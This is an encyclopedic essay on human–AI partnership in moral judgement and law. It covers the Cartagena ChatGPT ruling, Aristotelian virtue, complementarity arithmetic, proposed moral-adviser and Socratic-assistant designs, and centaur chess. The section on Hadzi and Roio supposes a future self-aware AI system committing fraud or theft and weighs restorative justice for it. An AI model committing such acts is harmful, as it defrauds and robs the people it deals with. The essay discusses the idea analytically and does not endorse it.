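# Whether humans and machines can reason about virtue together: partnership and conflict in moral judgement and law

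## What a partnership in moral judgement would be

Moral judgement is deciding what someone ought to do in a particular case. For most of history people have done this alone or with advice from others. Since late 2022 many have also put such questions to large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about where this leads. Some expect humans and machines to reason better together than either could alone. Others expect machines to weaken human judgement. Some hold that a machine has no moral judgement to contribute, while others would rather leave the decision entirely to the machine.

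Some judges have asked AI about the cases before them. On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on an appeal about an autistic boy whose mother, a single parent in extreme poverty, wanted their health insurer to waive the fees for his therapies and pay for his transport. Padilla upheld a lower court's decision in her favour, and his ruling included four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with the answers. He had asked whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, whether courts should grant claims of this kind, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court has decided similar cases in the patient's favour.

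In *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), on Verfassungsblog, the Colombian scholar Juan David Gutiérrez calculated that ChatGPT's text made up about 29% of Padilla's ruling. He complained that Padilla had treated the system as an oracle, promising in the ruling to corroborate its answers but including no evidence that anyone had done so. When Gutiérrez asked ChatGPT for the precedents behind its answers, it cited a judgment that did not exist. Padilla's defence was that a clerk could have given him the same text.

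The country's constitutional court, the Corte Constitucional, then considered in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. It held that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because Padilla had settled on his thesis, found the constitutional rules and a matching precedent, and solved the case before he used it. It also found that he had fallen short on transparency and responsibility. The Court relied heavily on the order of the paragraphs in his ruling, which is weak evidence of the order in which he reasoned. If its finding is right, ChatGPT made the ruling longer but did not help decide the case.

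In a partnership, human and machine would together judge better than either would alone, and the human would keep both the ability to judge and the responsibility for the judgement. The question is whether such an arrangement can exist and last. According to UNESCO's *AI in the Courtroom* (2024), the Court insisted that judges must make value judgements and cannot delegate them to machines. The classic reasons for this view come from Aristotle.

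### Virtue and practical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats virtue as a stable trait of character, such as justice or courage, that shows in what a person notices, feels, chooses and does. People acquire such traits by practice, not by nature. They become just by repeatedly doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. Practice can also form bad traits, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players.

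Aristotle uses a comparison with grammar to explain how someone can do just things without already being just. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion, but he knows grammar only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge. Virtue requires more than grammar does. To act justly, a person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. So a person who does the right thing because a machine recommended it may have done a just act without acting justly, even if the recommendation was perfect.

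Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to choose it for the right reasons. Aristotle argues that general rules are not enough for this, because matters of conduct have "no fixity" and the agent has to consider each occasion, as a doctor or a navigator does. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. This kind of knowledge comes from experience, which is why in his view the young can be good mathematicians but not yet practically wise. Practical wisdom also requires good character. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, good or bad, but practical wisdom includes seeing the right goal, and wickedness distorts a person's view of what that is.

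Aristotle also raises an objection that could now be made about machines. He asks why anyone should acquire practical wisdom when they could obey somebody who has it, just as people who want to be healthy go to a doctor instead of studying medicine. He replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He adds that people who do what the law ordains unwillingly, in ignorance or for some ulterior reason are not thereby just. This is a good reply to someone who wants to become a better person, but a much weaker one for the boy in Cartagena, to whom the judge's character matters only so far as it affects the ruling. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference. Those who care most about the person judging see little moral worth in obeying a machine, while those who care most about the person judged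 want to know whether its judgements are correct.

People can still take advice. Aristotle tells his readers to listen to the opinions of experienced people, even without proof, because experience has taught them to see situations correctly. Anyone consulting a chatbot most needs what he calls "understanding", the capacity to judge soundly what somebody else says about a practical matter.

Virtue jurisprudence, the legal version of the theory, holds that good judging depends on the judge's virtues, above all justice and practical wisdom. In *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2003), the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum argued that it best accounts for equity, the practice of correcting a general legal rule where applying it to the case at hand would be unjust. In a later public discussion, Catholic University of America's *The Judicial Virtues*, Solum said that a judge can fail by lacking respect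 for law and becoming a tyrant, or by having too much respect for it and applying the letter of a rule to situations that its purpose does not cover.

### Symbiosis and the ladder of roles

The idea of a "symbiosis" between people and computers goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He took the word from biology, using the example of a fig tree and an insect that depend on each other, the tree to reproduce and the insect to eat. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and putting other people's measurements into comparable form. He thought machines could take over this preparation, while people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results.

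Licklider distinguished this from "humanly extended machines", automated systems in which people do only the jobs that nobody has managed to automate. He did not think symbiosis would last for ever. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that this might take 10 years or 500. He also expected the division of labour to blur, much as it did in Padilla's ruling 63 years later. If man and computer both found relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested a course that agreed with the man's intuition, their contributions would be hard to separate.

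How much a machine takes over depends on its role, and the roles can be ranked from least to most authority. A source of information has the least. Another Colombian magistrate, María Victoria Quiñones, used ChatGPT this way soon after Padilla, asking it what an avatar is before she held a hearing in the metaverse. A questioner ranks next. It gives no verdict but presses the person to think harder, as Socrates did. An adviser recommends a course and leaves the decision to the person. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes proposals for both questioners and advisers, including an adviser that would work out what the user's own stated values imply. A drafter writes the ruling or the reasons for a human to correct and sign. A decider has the most authority, because its output takes effect without any human judging the case again.

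The same software can be on any of these rungs, depending on how a person uses it. In November 2026 a lawyer in East St Louis, Illinois, answered nearly all of a federal judge's questions by reading a chatbot's replies off his phone. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, found him "almost entirely dependent" on it and, as The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* reports, forbade the use of AI in argument before her. Padilla moved in a similar direction when he asked whether courts should grant claims like the one in front of him. Although his questions looked like requests for information, with that one he was asking for the verdict.

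### Three tests

An arrangement on one of these rungs is a partnership if it meets three conditions. The human and machine together must judge better than either does alone. The human must keep their own ability to judge while working with the machine. And a human must still be able to answer for the decision.

An arrangement can help a person reach the right judgement without improving his own ability to judge. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which gives its user the right product but does not improve his arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for him. Few people mind that, but if Aristotle is right that character forms through practice, relying on a moral calculator would do more harm. Critics fear that people would lose moral skill through lack of practice, which they call moral deskilling.

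Answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it as well as taking the consequences. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, reports that a federal court in Mississippi issued an order after a clerk had used an AI tool. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the court of appeals above it, vacated the injunction and sent the matter to a different judge. Although somebody did bear the consequences, nobody could defend the order's reasons, because they rested on invented authorities.

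### Better than either alone

Researchers call the first condition complementarity: the team does better than the better of its two members. The formal definition in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) starts from a set of cases with known correct answers. Write $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ for the errors of the human, the machine and the team. Complementarity holds when

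$$L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

Suppose, then, that a judge and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with these results:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only the human | 10 |
| Only the machine | 15 |
| Neither | 5 |

Out of 100 cases, the human alone gets 80 right and the machine alone gets 85. When they agree, the team uses their shared answer, which is right in 70 cases and wrong in 5, so its score depends on how it settles the 25 disagreements. A team that always picked the right side would score 95, the highest score possible. Tossing a coin in each disagreement would give 70 + 12.5 = 82.5 on average, which is better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone. Always siding with the machine would give 85, the same as the machine alone. To beat that, the human must choose the right side in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements.

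This is harder than it looks. If the human overrules the machine rightly in *a* cases and wrongly in *b*, the team scores 85 + *a* − *b*, so overruling helps only if he is right more often than wrong. But he is right in only 10 of the 25 cases where they disagree, so overruling the machine every time would lower the score. He has to tell the disagreements in which he has noticed something the machine missed from those in which he is mistaken. If he overruled it eight times and was right in six, the team would score 89.

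The ceiling depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models as the correlation between human and machine errors. If the scores stay at 80 and 85 but the human is right only where the machine is also right, the ceiling falls to 85, and skill in choosing between their answers can't help. If the two never erred on the same case, the ceiling would be 100. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that, as machine ability grows, complementarity is possible only if the machine becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the human. Licklider's interim corresponds to the interval between these two thresholds. That interval narrows as the overlap between human and machine increases, and a system that learned its morals from human writing may well share many human errors.

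Experiments have given the idea limited support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were more promising on tasks where the human alone outperformed the AI. There are probably fewer such tasks now, because the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and AI systems have improved enormously since. However, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for studies that let participants learn and test the effect, since people who cannot learn how to work with an AI system cannot adapt how they use it. To the extent that the older experiments left out such learning, their average result reflects how people perform when they are new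 to working with the AI.

### Judging without an answer key

This arithmetic depends on someone knowing the right answers, and for part of what a judge decides, someone does. Colombian law exempts disabled people from fees connected with their rehabilitation, and the Corte Constitucional named two statutes and a decree that grant the exemption. ChatGPT had reached the right conclusion but cited a law that, as Gutiérrez noted, was only tangentially pertinent. An examiner could grade that answer fairly easily.

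The lower courts had ordered the insurer to pay for the boy's transport to his prescribed therapies. The Corte Constitucional thought this too narrow for a family in extreme poverty and extended the order to every journey his treatment requires, for as long as his parents cannot pay. None of Padilla's four questions had mentioned transport. A machine that answers questions is of little help with a need that the person asking has not noticed, and Aristotle thought practical wisdom was largely about noticing. There is no answer key to settle whether the higher court saw the case more truly or only had the last word.

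Aristotle's theory makes the difficulty worse. He defines virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency, as determined by a person of practical wisdom, and Solum likewise makes the fully virtuous judge the standard of legal correctness. Anyone grading the team would therefore first have to find a wise judge, and people who disagree about a hard case are likely to disagree about who is wise. The constitutional lawyer Jamal Greene, replying to Solum in the Catholic University of America discussion, suggested that terms such as "equal protection" and "liberty" are essentially contested, that is, the dispute over what they require is part of their meaning.

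There are substitutes, but none is very good. Scoring verdicts against the majority of a panel measures agreement with the majority, and penalizes a person who saw something the others missed. Scoring them against later appeals measures skill at predicting appeal courts. A machine trained on millions of human opinions could score well on both measures without improving anyone's judgement. Observing how people behave when a machine advises them is easier. Researchers can ask for a person's view before and after the advice, deliberately include contradictory recommendations, and record who objects and who can still give reasons after the machine is removed.

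## The case for machines as moral advisers and questioners

People often fail to meet moral standards they accept. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup. She doesn't know what the cup is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin, and she has no time to find out, so she often puts it in the wrong bin. A shopper who cares about animals but chooses eggs by the picture on the box makes the same kind of mistake.

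Feelings also distort how people use the information they have. Someone who fears an outcome tends to overestimate its likelihood, and racist intuitions can distort the judgements even of people who are sincerely committed to equality. Others judge well but don't act on their judgement, because they are weak-willed or in a bad temper. Governments are inconsistent too. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but nobody imposed these for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. Sudden, unfamiliar diseases frighten people more, but that is a poor reason for treating their liberty differently.

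Philosophers use the term "moral enhancement" for technologies that would make people morally better. Some have suggested drugs, such as serotonin to moderate aggression. Giubilini and Savulescu think software has an advantage, because the user can examine its advice from outside, while someone who has taken a drug must assess its effects with the dispositions it has altered. They admit the advantage is partial, since the user will judge the advice by the same values that went into it.

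Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, distinguish "exhaustive" enhancement, in which people improve by doing what the machine tells them, from "auxiliary" enhancement, in which the machine helps and the person decides. Eric Dietrich made the most extreme exhaustive proposal in 2001, when he argued that machines will surpass people morally by so much that humanity should choose extinction and leave the planet to them. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object that nobody could check such a machine's answers without already knowing the right ones. If people had lost their own moral skills, nobody could correct its mistakes. The strongest case for machines is therefore for auxiliary enhancement, though its supporters disagree about what kind of help the machine should give.

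### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu took their model from the American philosopher Roderick Firth, who argued in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say how an "ideal observer" would react to it, for instance with disapproval. This observer knows all non-moral facts and can picture them all at once. He has no stake in the matter, no passions and no inconsistencies, but is otherwise a normal human being. Critics complained that no such person exists. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could help people come closer to this ideal.

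Their Artificial Moral Advisor starts from moral criteria that the user supplies. She might say that animal welfare matters to her, or choose a ready-made set, such as one prepared by a Catholic expert. If she can't put her values into words, the software asks what she would think right in various situations and infers rules from her answers. When she faces a choice, it gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they meet her criteria, but leaves the decision to her. Couples could link their advisers, so that a man booking a restaurant gets a reminder that his partner is vegetarian.

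All of this advice depends on the user's own principles, so two users may receive opposite recommendations about the same steak, whereas Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict. Giubilini and Savulescu don't believe that morality is relative. They start from the user's values out of respect for her autonomy, and they would have a panel of experts add "moral filters" so that the software never advises anyone to kill or steal.

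Such advice is hard to object to when it concerns cups and eggs. An app from the Humane Eating Project already found restaurants that served vegetarian food or humanely raised meat, and people could use it without giving up their own moral judgement. An adviser would also have helped with the part of the Cartagena case that had a clear legal answer, since it could look up the law that exempts disabled people from fees. The boy's transport is a harder question. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the software to take over one function of emotion, drawing attention to the morally important features of a situation. But it would look for the features that matter under its user's criteria, so a judge who had never thought about bus fares might get no help with them.

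Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the software can't perform two other functions of emotion. It can't approve of something for the user, if approval is itself a feeling, and it can't make her act on its advice. Some people with brain damage know how they should behave but don't behave that way, because they have lost emotions such as shame and sympathy. At most, the software could warn people about themselves. Sensors in clothing or contact lenses might detect a state that makes aggression likely, and the software could then suggest putting off a difficult conversation.

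A machine adviser helps a person's reasoning most when she dislikes its advice. Suppose she asks it to follow utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good for everyone impartially, and it tells her to give half her income to charity. She might do so, give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Such adjustments aim at what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. She learns from the advice only if she asks why she dislikes it, rather than obeying at once or ignoring it.

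### Questions instead of recommendations

Lara and Deckers object that a user can follow such an adviser without understanding how the advice follows from her values. They propose a Socratic assistant. The user brings a problem and her opinion about it. The software supplies relevant facts, asks what she means when she uses a word loosely, and points out contradictions, invalid inferences and likely biases. It might ask, "Is this your last reason?" It has no moral theory of its own, and she reaches the decision herself. It gives advice only after she has decided, on how to carry out the decision, with examples of what other people did in similar situations.

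Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, expanded the idea into a conversational bot called SocrAI, which would continuously question users to teach them to test their moral beliefs for empirical, conceptual, logical and ethical rigour, eventually without the bot. In Cartagena, such an assistant would have asked Padilla why he thought the fees were a barrier to care, and his ruling might have quoted his own answers instead of ChatGPT's.

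*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) uses an example about the weather to explain why a question should teach more than a recommendation. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window. Either way she learns that it is raining, but if he tells her, her knowledge depends on his reliability, whereas if he points, she sees the rain for herself. Similarly, someone who has only been told that stealing is wrong may not know what to do in a slightly different case, while someone who understands why it is wrong has a reason to apply. Landes and colleagues therefore want "inspiration machines", which get people to see moral reasons for themselves, rather than "authority machines", which issue directives.

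Inspiration can also help when its source is unreliable, which matters for software that makes things up. In a second example, Sonja is a biologist, and Rahij greets her with his usual joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back and realizes that she has. Rahij knew nothing about the error, but his remark was still useful because she checked. Similarly, a mistaken suggestion from a chatbot does little harm to somebody who examines it, and may even set her thinking, while a mistaken instruction could do a great deal of harm to somebody who obeys it.

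Lucky jokes are unreliable, though. Landes and colleagues point out that Sonja would normally laugh at Rahij and carry on, but would take the same remark seriously from a colleague trained in statistics. An inspiration machine has to be credible enough that people think about its output, but not so credible that they simply accept it. Yet whatever makes a machine seem worth listening to, such as wide knowledge or a record of being right, also tempts people to obey it. Landes and colleagues describe this balance but don't show how to achieve it, and they admit that building a machine to make decisions more laborious goes against what people expect from a digital assistant.

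Giubilini has since moved some way towards this position. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), he and several co-authors argue that many earlier designs overlooked how often people's values change and how often people hold values they have never recognized. Their proposal, iSAGE, is a language model that learns from a user's past decisions and stated views. It would show her what she seems to value and where her choices depart from it, as a starting point for reflection. Landes and colleagues count iSAGE as an inspiration machine, though this judgement is not fully independent because Voinea helped write both papers. Whether the classification holds also depends on how people use iSAGE. A program that has such detailed information about someone's values could just as easily tell her what to do, and she might trust it more because it sounded like her.

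### Several voices in place of one

Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of a Socratic machine but find Lara and Deckers's version too bland. The real Socrates argued for his own views, and they doubt that anyone learns much about morality from a "neutral librarian". In their view, people have made moral progress through a long argument between rival traditions, in speech and in books, and a machine that helps with moral reasoning should reproduce that argument.

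Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of "AI mentors", each trained on one tradition of thought. A virtual Epictetus would answer as a Stoic and a virtual Confucius as a Confucian, and a tradition might have several competing mentors. The user brings a question, and the mentors argue about it with her and with each other. They compare the transcript to a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author, editor and publisher. Each mentor would be partial, just as scientists favour their own hypotheses, and the others would be there to expose its weaknesses.

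When Volkman and Gabriels wrote, the best evidence that their proposal could work was a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own writing. Today's models are far more capable, and the proposal no longer looks technically difficult, but it is unclear whether it would make anybody wiser. They would judge the user as one judges a philosophy student, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of her contributions to the discussion. That is a sensible test of practical reasoning, although a person can pass it and still behave badly.

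They accept that a crowd of disagreeing mentors would make moral decisions harder, and say that making things harder is the philosopher's proper role. This is a good answer for people who have time to deliberate, but it doesn't help the shopper with the eggs, who was already short of time. The two kinds of machine address different weaknesses. The adviser makes up for haste and missing information, while the mentors help people who have never thought their values through.

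### Companions that explain and accompany

All these designs help people before they act, but Dorobantu and Wilks (2019), in *Moral Orthoses*, want a machine that helps people understand their actions afterwards. In medicine, an orthosis is a brace that supports a part of the body rather than replacing it as a prosthesis does. A moral orthosis is a program that works alongside a person or another machine and explains their behaviour. Dorobantu and Wilks think people and machines both need one, because people have hardly more access to the real causes of their own behaviour than engineers have to the workings of a trained neural network.

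The human version builds on Wilks's earlier idea of a Companion, a program that stays with one person and learns about her through years of conversation. She tells it about her habits and her history, and perhaps makes confessions to it. When she wonders why she acted as she did, the Companion offers the best explanation it can find, and she can consult it as a form of therapy. Dorobantu and Wilks compare it with diaries and photographs, which also show people things about themselves that they had missed, and with courts, which explain bad actions in terms of motives and desires.

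In a trial, opposing sides attack each other's explanations of the same act. A Companion's main weakness is that it would have no such opponent and would get most of its evidence from the person whose conduct it was explaining. If she has always told herself that she shouts at her son because he is careless, the Companion may well repeat that explanation to her. A second source of evidence, or one of Volkman and Gabriels's rival mentors, would make the explanation more trustworthy.

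In *Human-Artificial Intelligence Symbiosis*, Miletić (2021) proposes pairing people with an AI companion from childhood. Some people will refuse any technology that claims to make them more moral, and general methods fit individuals badly. Miletić argues that a companion the child comes to know could earn trust and adapt to each stage of moral development. It would read the child's emotions, use ethical models to form advice, and provide encouragement and emotional stability. He calls the result "moral augmentation" and the relationship a symbiosis.

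Miletić's model for this is the partnership between a police or military dog and its handler, who learn to trust each other. The comparison suits an adult working with a specialized machine, where each has abilities that the other lacks and the human remains responsible. Miletić holds that machines can be reliable but not responsible. But a handler is a trained adult who knows what the dog is for, while a seven-year-old has no comparable knowledge of ethics, and in most conversations the companion would know more than the child. In Licklider's symbiosis, people set the goals, and here somebody other than the child would have to set them. Miletić sees part of the danger. He warns that the way companions are distributed could worsen inequalities of power and threaten democratic processes, and he proposes regulation.

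### The stolen phone

Phronimo, a moral adviser designed in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, would question the user through Socratic dialogue and also give her guidance. Its name comes from Aristotle's word for a person of practical wisdom. Its reasoning would follow the philosopher Christine Swanton's pluralistic virtue ethics, which recognizes many moral demands without reducing them to a single principle. Phronimo would work in one setting at a time, such as a school classroom, and have detailed knowledge of what the virtues require there.

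The thesis tests Phronimo on the case of an inexperienced teacher whose student has stolen her phone. Suppose she has the phone back, knows which boy took it, and must decide before the end of the day whether to report him. Three of the designs would respond to her quite differently.

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would work from criteria she had given it earlier, such as treating students equally and keeping them in school. It would look up the school's rules and how the school had dealt with other thefts, estimate what a suspension would do to the boy, and rank her options within seconds. It might put reporting him and asking for a lighter penalty first, and a private warning second. If she had put more weight on mercy, it might have reversed the order. If she hadn't thought to mention the boy's circumstances at home, it might not have considered them.

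Lara and Deckers's assistant would not rank anything. It might ask what she means by "equally", since another student who stole may have had a very different reason. It might also ask whether she would report the boy if he had taken somebody else's phone, and whether she is angry. She might discover that she wanted to report him mostly because she was humiliated in front of the class. She might also understand the problem much better by the end of the day but still not have made a decision.

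Phronimo would also ask questions, but they would be based on an account of what makes a good teacher. It would ask what honesty towards the school and care for the boy require of her, and whether the two conflict. It might then suggest that she speak to him alone, tell him plainly that she has to report the theft, and stay involved in what happens to him afterwards. A teacher with different values would get similar guidance, because the virtues are built into Phronimo rather than taken from the user.

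Phronimo looks best for this teacher. Aristotle thought practical wisdom comes from experience, and she has little experience. She may not know which criteria to give the adviser, and the Socratic assistant can draw out only what she already half knows. But Phronimo's designer has made some of her moral decisions for her by settling which virtues a teacher should have and how much each counts. That would be harder to justify for an experienced teacher, who may understand her classroom better than the designer does.

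### Whose values the machine encodes

The most common objection to machine advisers is that somebody has to choose their values, and people disagree about values. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that there is no universal consensus to build in. Moral principles conflict with one another, have exceptions, and need updating as views change. Dorobantu and Wilks illustrate the need for updating by imagining that an earlier generation had invented AI and permanently given it their values, in which case today's machines might be defending slavery.

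Giubilini and Savulescu answer by letting each user supply her own values, within the limits set by the filters. But the filters also express values, even when they seem uncontroversial, like a rule against advising anyone to kill. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that exceptions to this rule, such as killing to save others, are very rare in everyday life. They are more common than that suggests, because families and doctors regularly decide whether to withdraw treatment, and people disagree about which of those decisions count as killing. An adviser would have to take a side in that disagreement or stay silent and fail some users when they most wanted advice.

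Volkman and Gabriels argue that this creates a dilemma for every auxiliary design. If the machine only helps people apply the values they already have, it respects their differences but can't improve them much morally. If it nudges them towards better values, anyone who doesn't share those values must either obey it or carry on as before, and for that person the enhancement becomes exhaustive.

An adviser that reflects its user's values can still correct her when she acts against them. A manager who believes in equality but keeps turning down black applicants would learn something unwelcome from a machine that checked her decisions against that principle. Most of the failures that Giubilini and Savulescu begin with are of this kind. Volkman and Gabriels agree that greater consistency and better information are worth having, since most people are not so wrong that clearer thinking would make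 them worse.

A consistent racist, by contrast, could give the adviser his principles and get back more efficient ways of acting on them, except where a filter stopped him. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the adviser would unsettle such users by showing them the full consequences of their actions, or by telling them what admired people chose in similar situations. They say it would ideally be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". But persuading people out of their values means choosing better ones for them, which is the other horn of the dilemma. Persuasion may also fail. Landes and colleagues cite evidence that people generally think their own moral values are superior to other people's, and they suspect users will feel their moral work is finished once they have configured the machine.

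Consistency can also preserve injustice. Volkman and Gabriels give the example of Rosa Parks, who broke Alabama's segregation law in 1955 by keeping her seat on a bus. A machine built to apply existing norms consistently would have told her to stand up. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply, correctly, that their adviser would have applied her norms and not Alabama's. Such an adviser helps people whose convictions are ahead of their society's, but not a passenger who had grown up with segregation and never questioned it.

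*Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether moral expertise exists at all. The question is open, but some designs depend on the answer more than others. Phronimo needs expertise about the virtues, at least within a classroom. The Socratic assistant only needs to be good at spotting bad arguments, a skill that some people clearly have more of than others.

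### Questions that lead

The objection about values can also apply to a machine that only asks questions, because a question can imply a verdict. Landes and colleagues describe Socratic designs as avoiding the risk that people will treat them as authorities, but their own example, "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", makes clear which answer the speaker wants. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions asks whether the user is aware that her claim has no scientific basis, which amounts to telling her that it has none.

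Open questions can steer people too. Asking the teacher what a suspension would do to the boy draws her towards leniency, while asking what the rest of the class will conclude if nothing happens to him draws her towards reporting him. A careful assistant would ask both, but it has to leave out most of the other questions it could ask, and those choices reflect somebody's view of what matters. In one respect they are harder to resist than a recommendation, because the teacher can see a recommendation and reject it, but she can't easily object to a question that the assistant never asked.

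Volkman and Gabriels have the best answer to the worry that no questioner can be neutral. They argue that it is safer to have several questioners whose leanings are known. A user of a Stoic mentor knows what kind of advice to expect and can ask a rival mentor to criticize it. Somebody still has to decide which traditions to include, and a user can keep returning to whichever mentor agrees with her. But libraries have both problems too, and people don't usually think a single neutral book would be better.

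Landes and colleagues reply instead that the user's attitude matters more than whether the machine makes statements or asks questions. A person who treats the machine as something to argue with can learn even from a flat assertion that eating steak is right because it gives her the most pleasure, since she can examine a common reason and decide what she thinks of it. Someone who treats it as an oracle will take even an open question as a hint. This seems right, but it weakens their case for inspiration machines, because the same software will inspire one user and be an authority to another. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish problems in how people respond to advice from problems in the machine's values, and they ask whether someone who acts more morally on its advice has become a more moral person.

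There is little evidence so far about how people would respond to these designs. The bioethicist Jon Rueda, who favours SocrAI, said in Nautilus' *Can AI help us be better people* (2026) that nobody had developed it commercially, although anyone can now ask an ordinary chatbot to play Socrates. Prototypes of other advisers exist, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes one made from several language models working together. In *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe studied whether Socratic dialogue can cultivate virtues such as justice and practical wisdom among people who work with AI. Their seven participants all came from one department of a bank, and a human led the discussion.

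## The case for human and machine working together in law

A partnership with a machine needs a stronger justification in law than in personal moral decisions, because a moral adviser mainly affects the person who chose to consult it, while a judge's adviser also affects the parties, who usually had no say in the choice. *Restorative Justice in Artificial Intelligence Crimes* (Hadzi and Roio, 2019) makes the most ambitious proposal. The essay, by a media researcher and a software developer, is closer to a political manifesto than to a plan for a court.

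### Advanced jurisprudence

Hadzi and Roio start from the claim that law favours the powerful. They draw on legal scholars who argue that elites write the rules, and on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that courts teach people to discipline themselves, so that the rules meet little resistance. They then argue that AI may well serve the powerful too, because the people who can afford to develop and use it also have the means to shape the laws about it.

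They admit that this is difficult to prove. Most of the theorists they cite were writing about law, and the essay extends their arguments to AI largely by substituting AI for law. William Chambliss and Robert Seidman, whom they cite on elites, also held that legislation comes from many interests that often conflict. In the Cartagena case, the law and ChatGPT both favoured a poor family over an insurer. One case can't refute a claim about a general tendency, but it shows that a machine repeating the law doesn't always help the stronger party.

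Their remedy begins with virtue. The British journalist Paul Mason argued in *Clear Bright Future* (2019) that only virtue ethics can put thinking machines under collective human control. He would subordinate safety codes and goals such as maximum happiness to virtue ethics, which would direct the technology to create and maintain human freedom. Democracy and regulation would settle the competing claims of classes, genders and nations. Developers would have to agree to legal standards before they built anything, and nobody could deploy AI where no rules applied. A utilitarian could also support democracy and legal standards, so only the demand that AI serve human freedom depends on virtue ethics. Even that demand gives machines a goal without describing what a just or honest machine would be like.

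Hadzi and Roio propose replacing punishment with restorative justice for "AI crimes", such as fraud or theft by a future self-aware AI system. In restorative justice, victim and offender meet, discuss the offence and agree how to repair the harm. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie complained that victims suffer a second time in ordinary trials, because lawyers do the arguing and victims have very little say. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that restorative justice makes reoffending harder. The meetings also cost less than trials because people represent themselves, so poorer victims could afford them.

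They describe this self-aware system as speculative and their alternative to the present legal system as "practically unattainable", although Hadzi (2020), in *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the latter doubt to others by writing that "some might say" so. They see shame as the main obstacle. Braithwaite's theory helps to explain why. He contrasted shaming that makes the offender an outcast with shaming that condemns the act and then welcomes the offender back. That welcome means something only to an offender who minded the condemnation. A machine without shame could describe what it had done and agree to terms, but the victim would have no reason to think it was sorry.

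Hadzi and Roio suggest a symbiosis between humans and technology, an "advanced jurisprudence" along the lines of Garry Kasparov's "advanced chess". In *Re-Centralization of AI focusing on Social Justice*, a reworking of the essay, Hadzi and Roio (2021) add that human and machine would pursue virtue together instead of being in conflict, but they don't explain who would do what. The machine's role has also changed from offender to colleague, which makes its lack of shame matter less. A judge can use a program's accurate summary of the case law even if the program feels no regret. The proposal's value to courts therefore depends mostly on how well chess works as a model for judging.

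### What the chess teams achieved

Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted advanced chess, in which players consult a program during the game so they can leave calculation to it and concentrate on plans. Players call such a team a centaur, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. According to *The centaur programmer* (2023), computers beat human champions at an open tournament in 2005, as people expected, but mixed teams unexpectedly beat the computers.

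Mixed teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs, showed complementarity in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, count eight such tournaments and report that a centaur consistently finished first, although chess programs were already stronger than any human. The human and the program analysed the position together, and the human chose the move. Centaur players said that knowing their program's relative strengths was important to their success.

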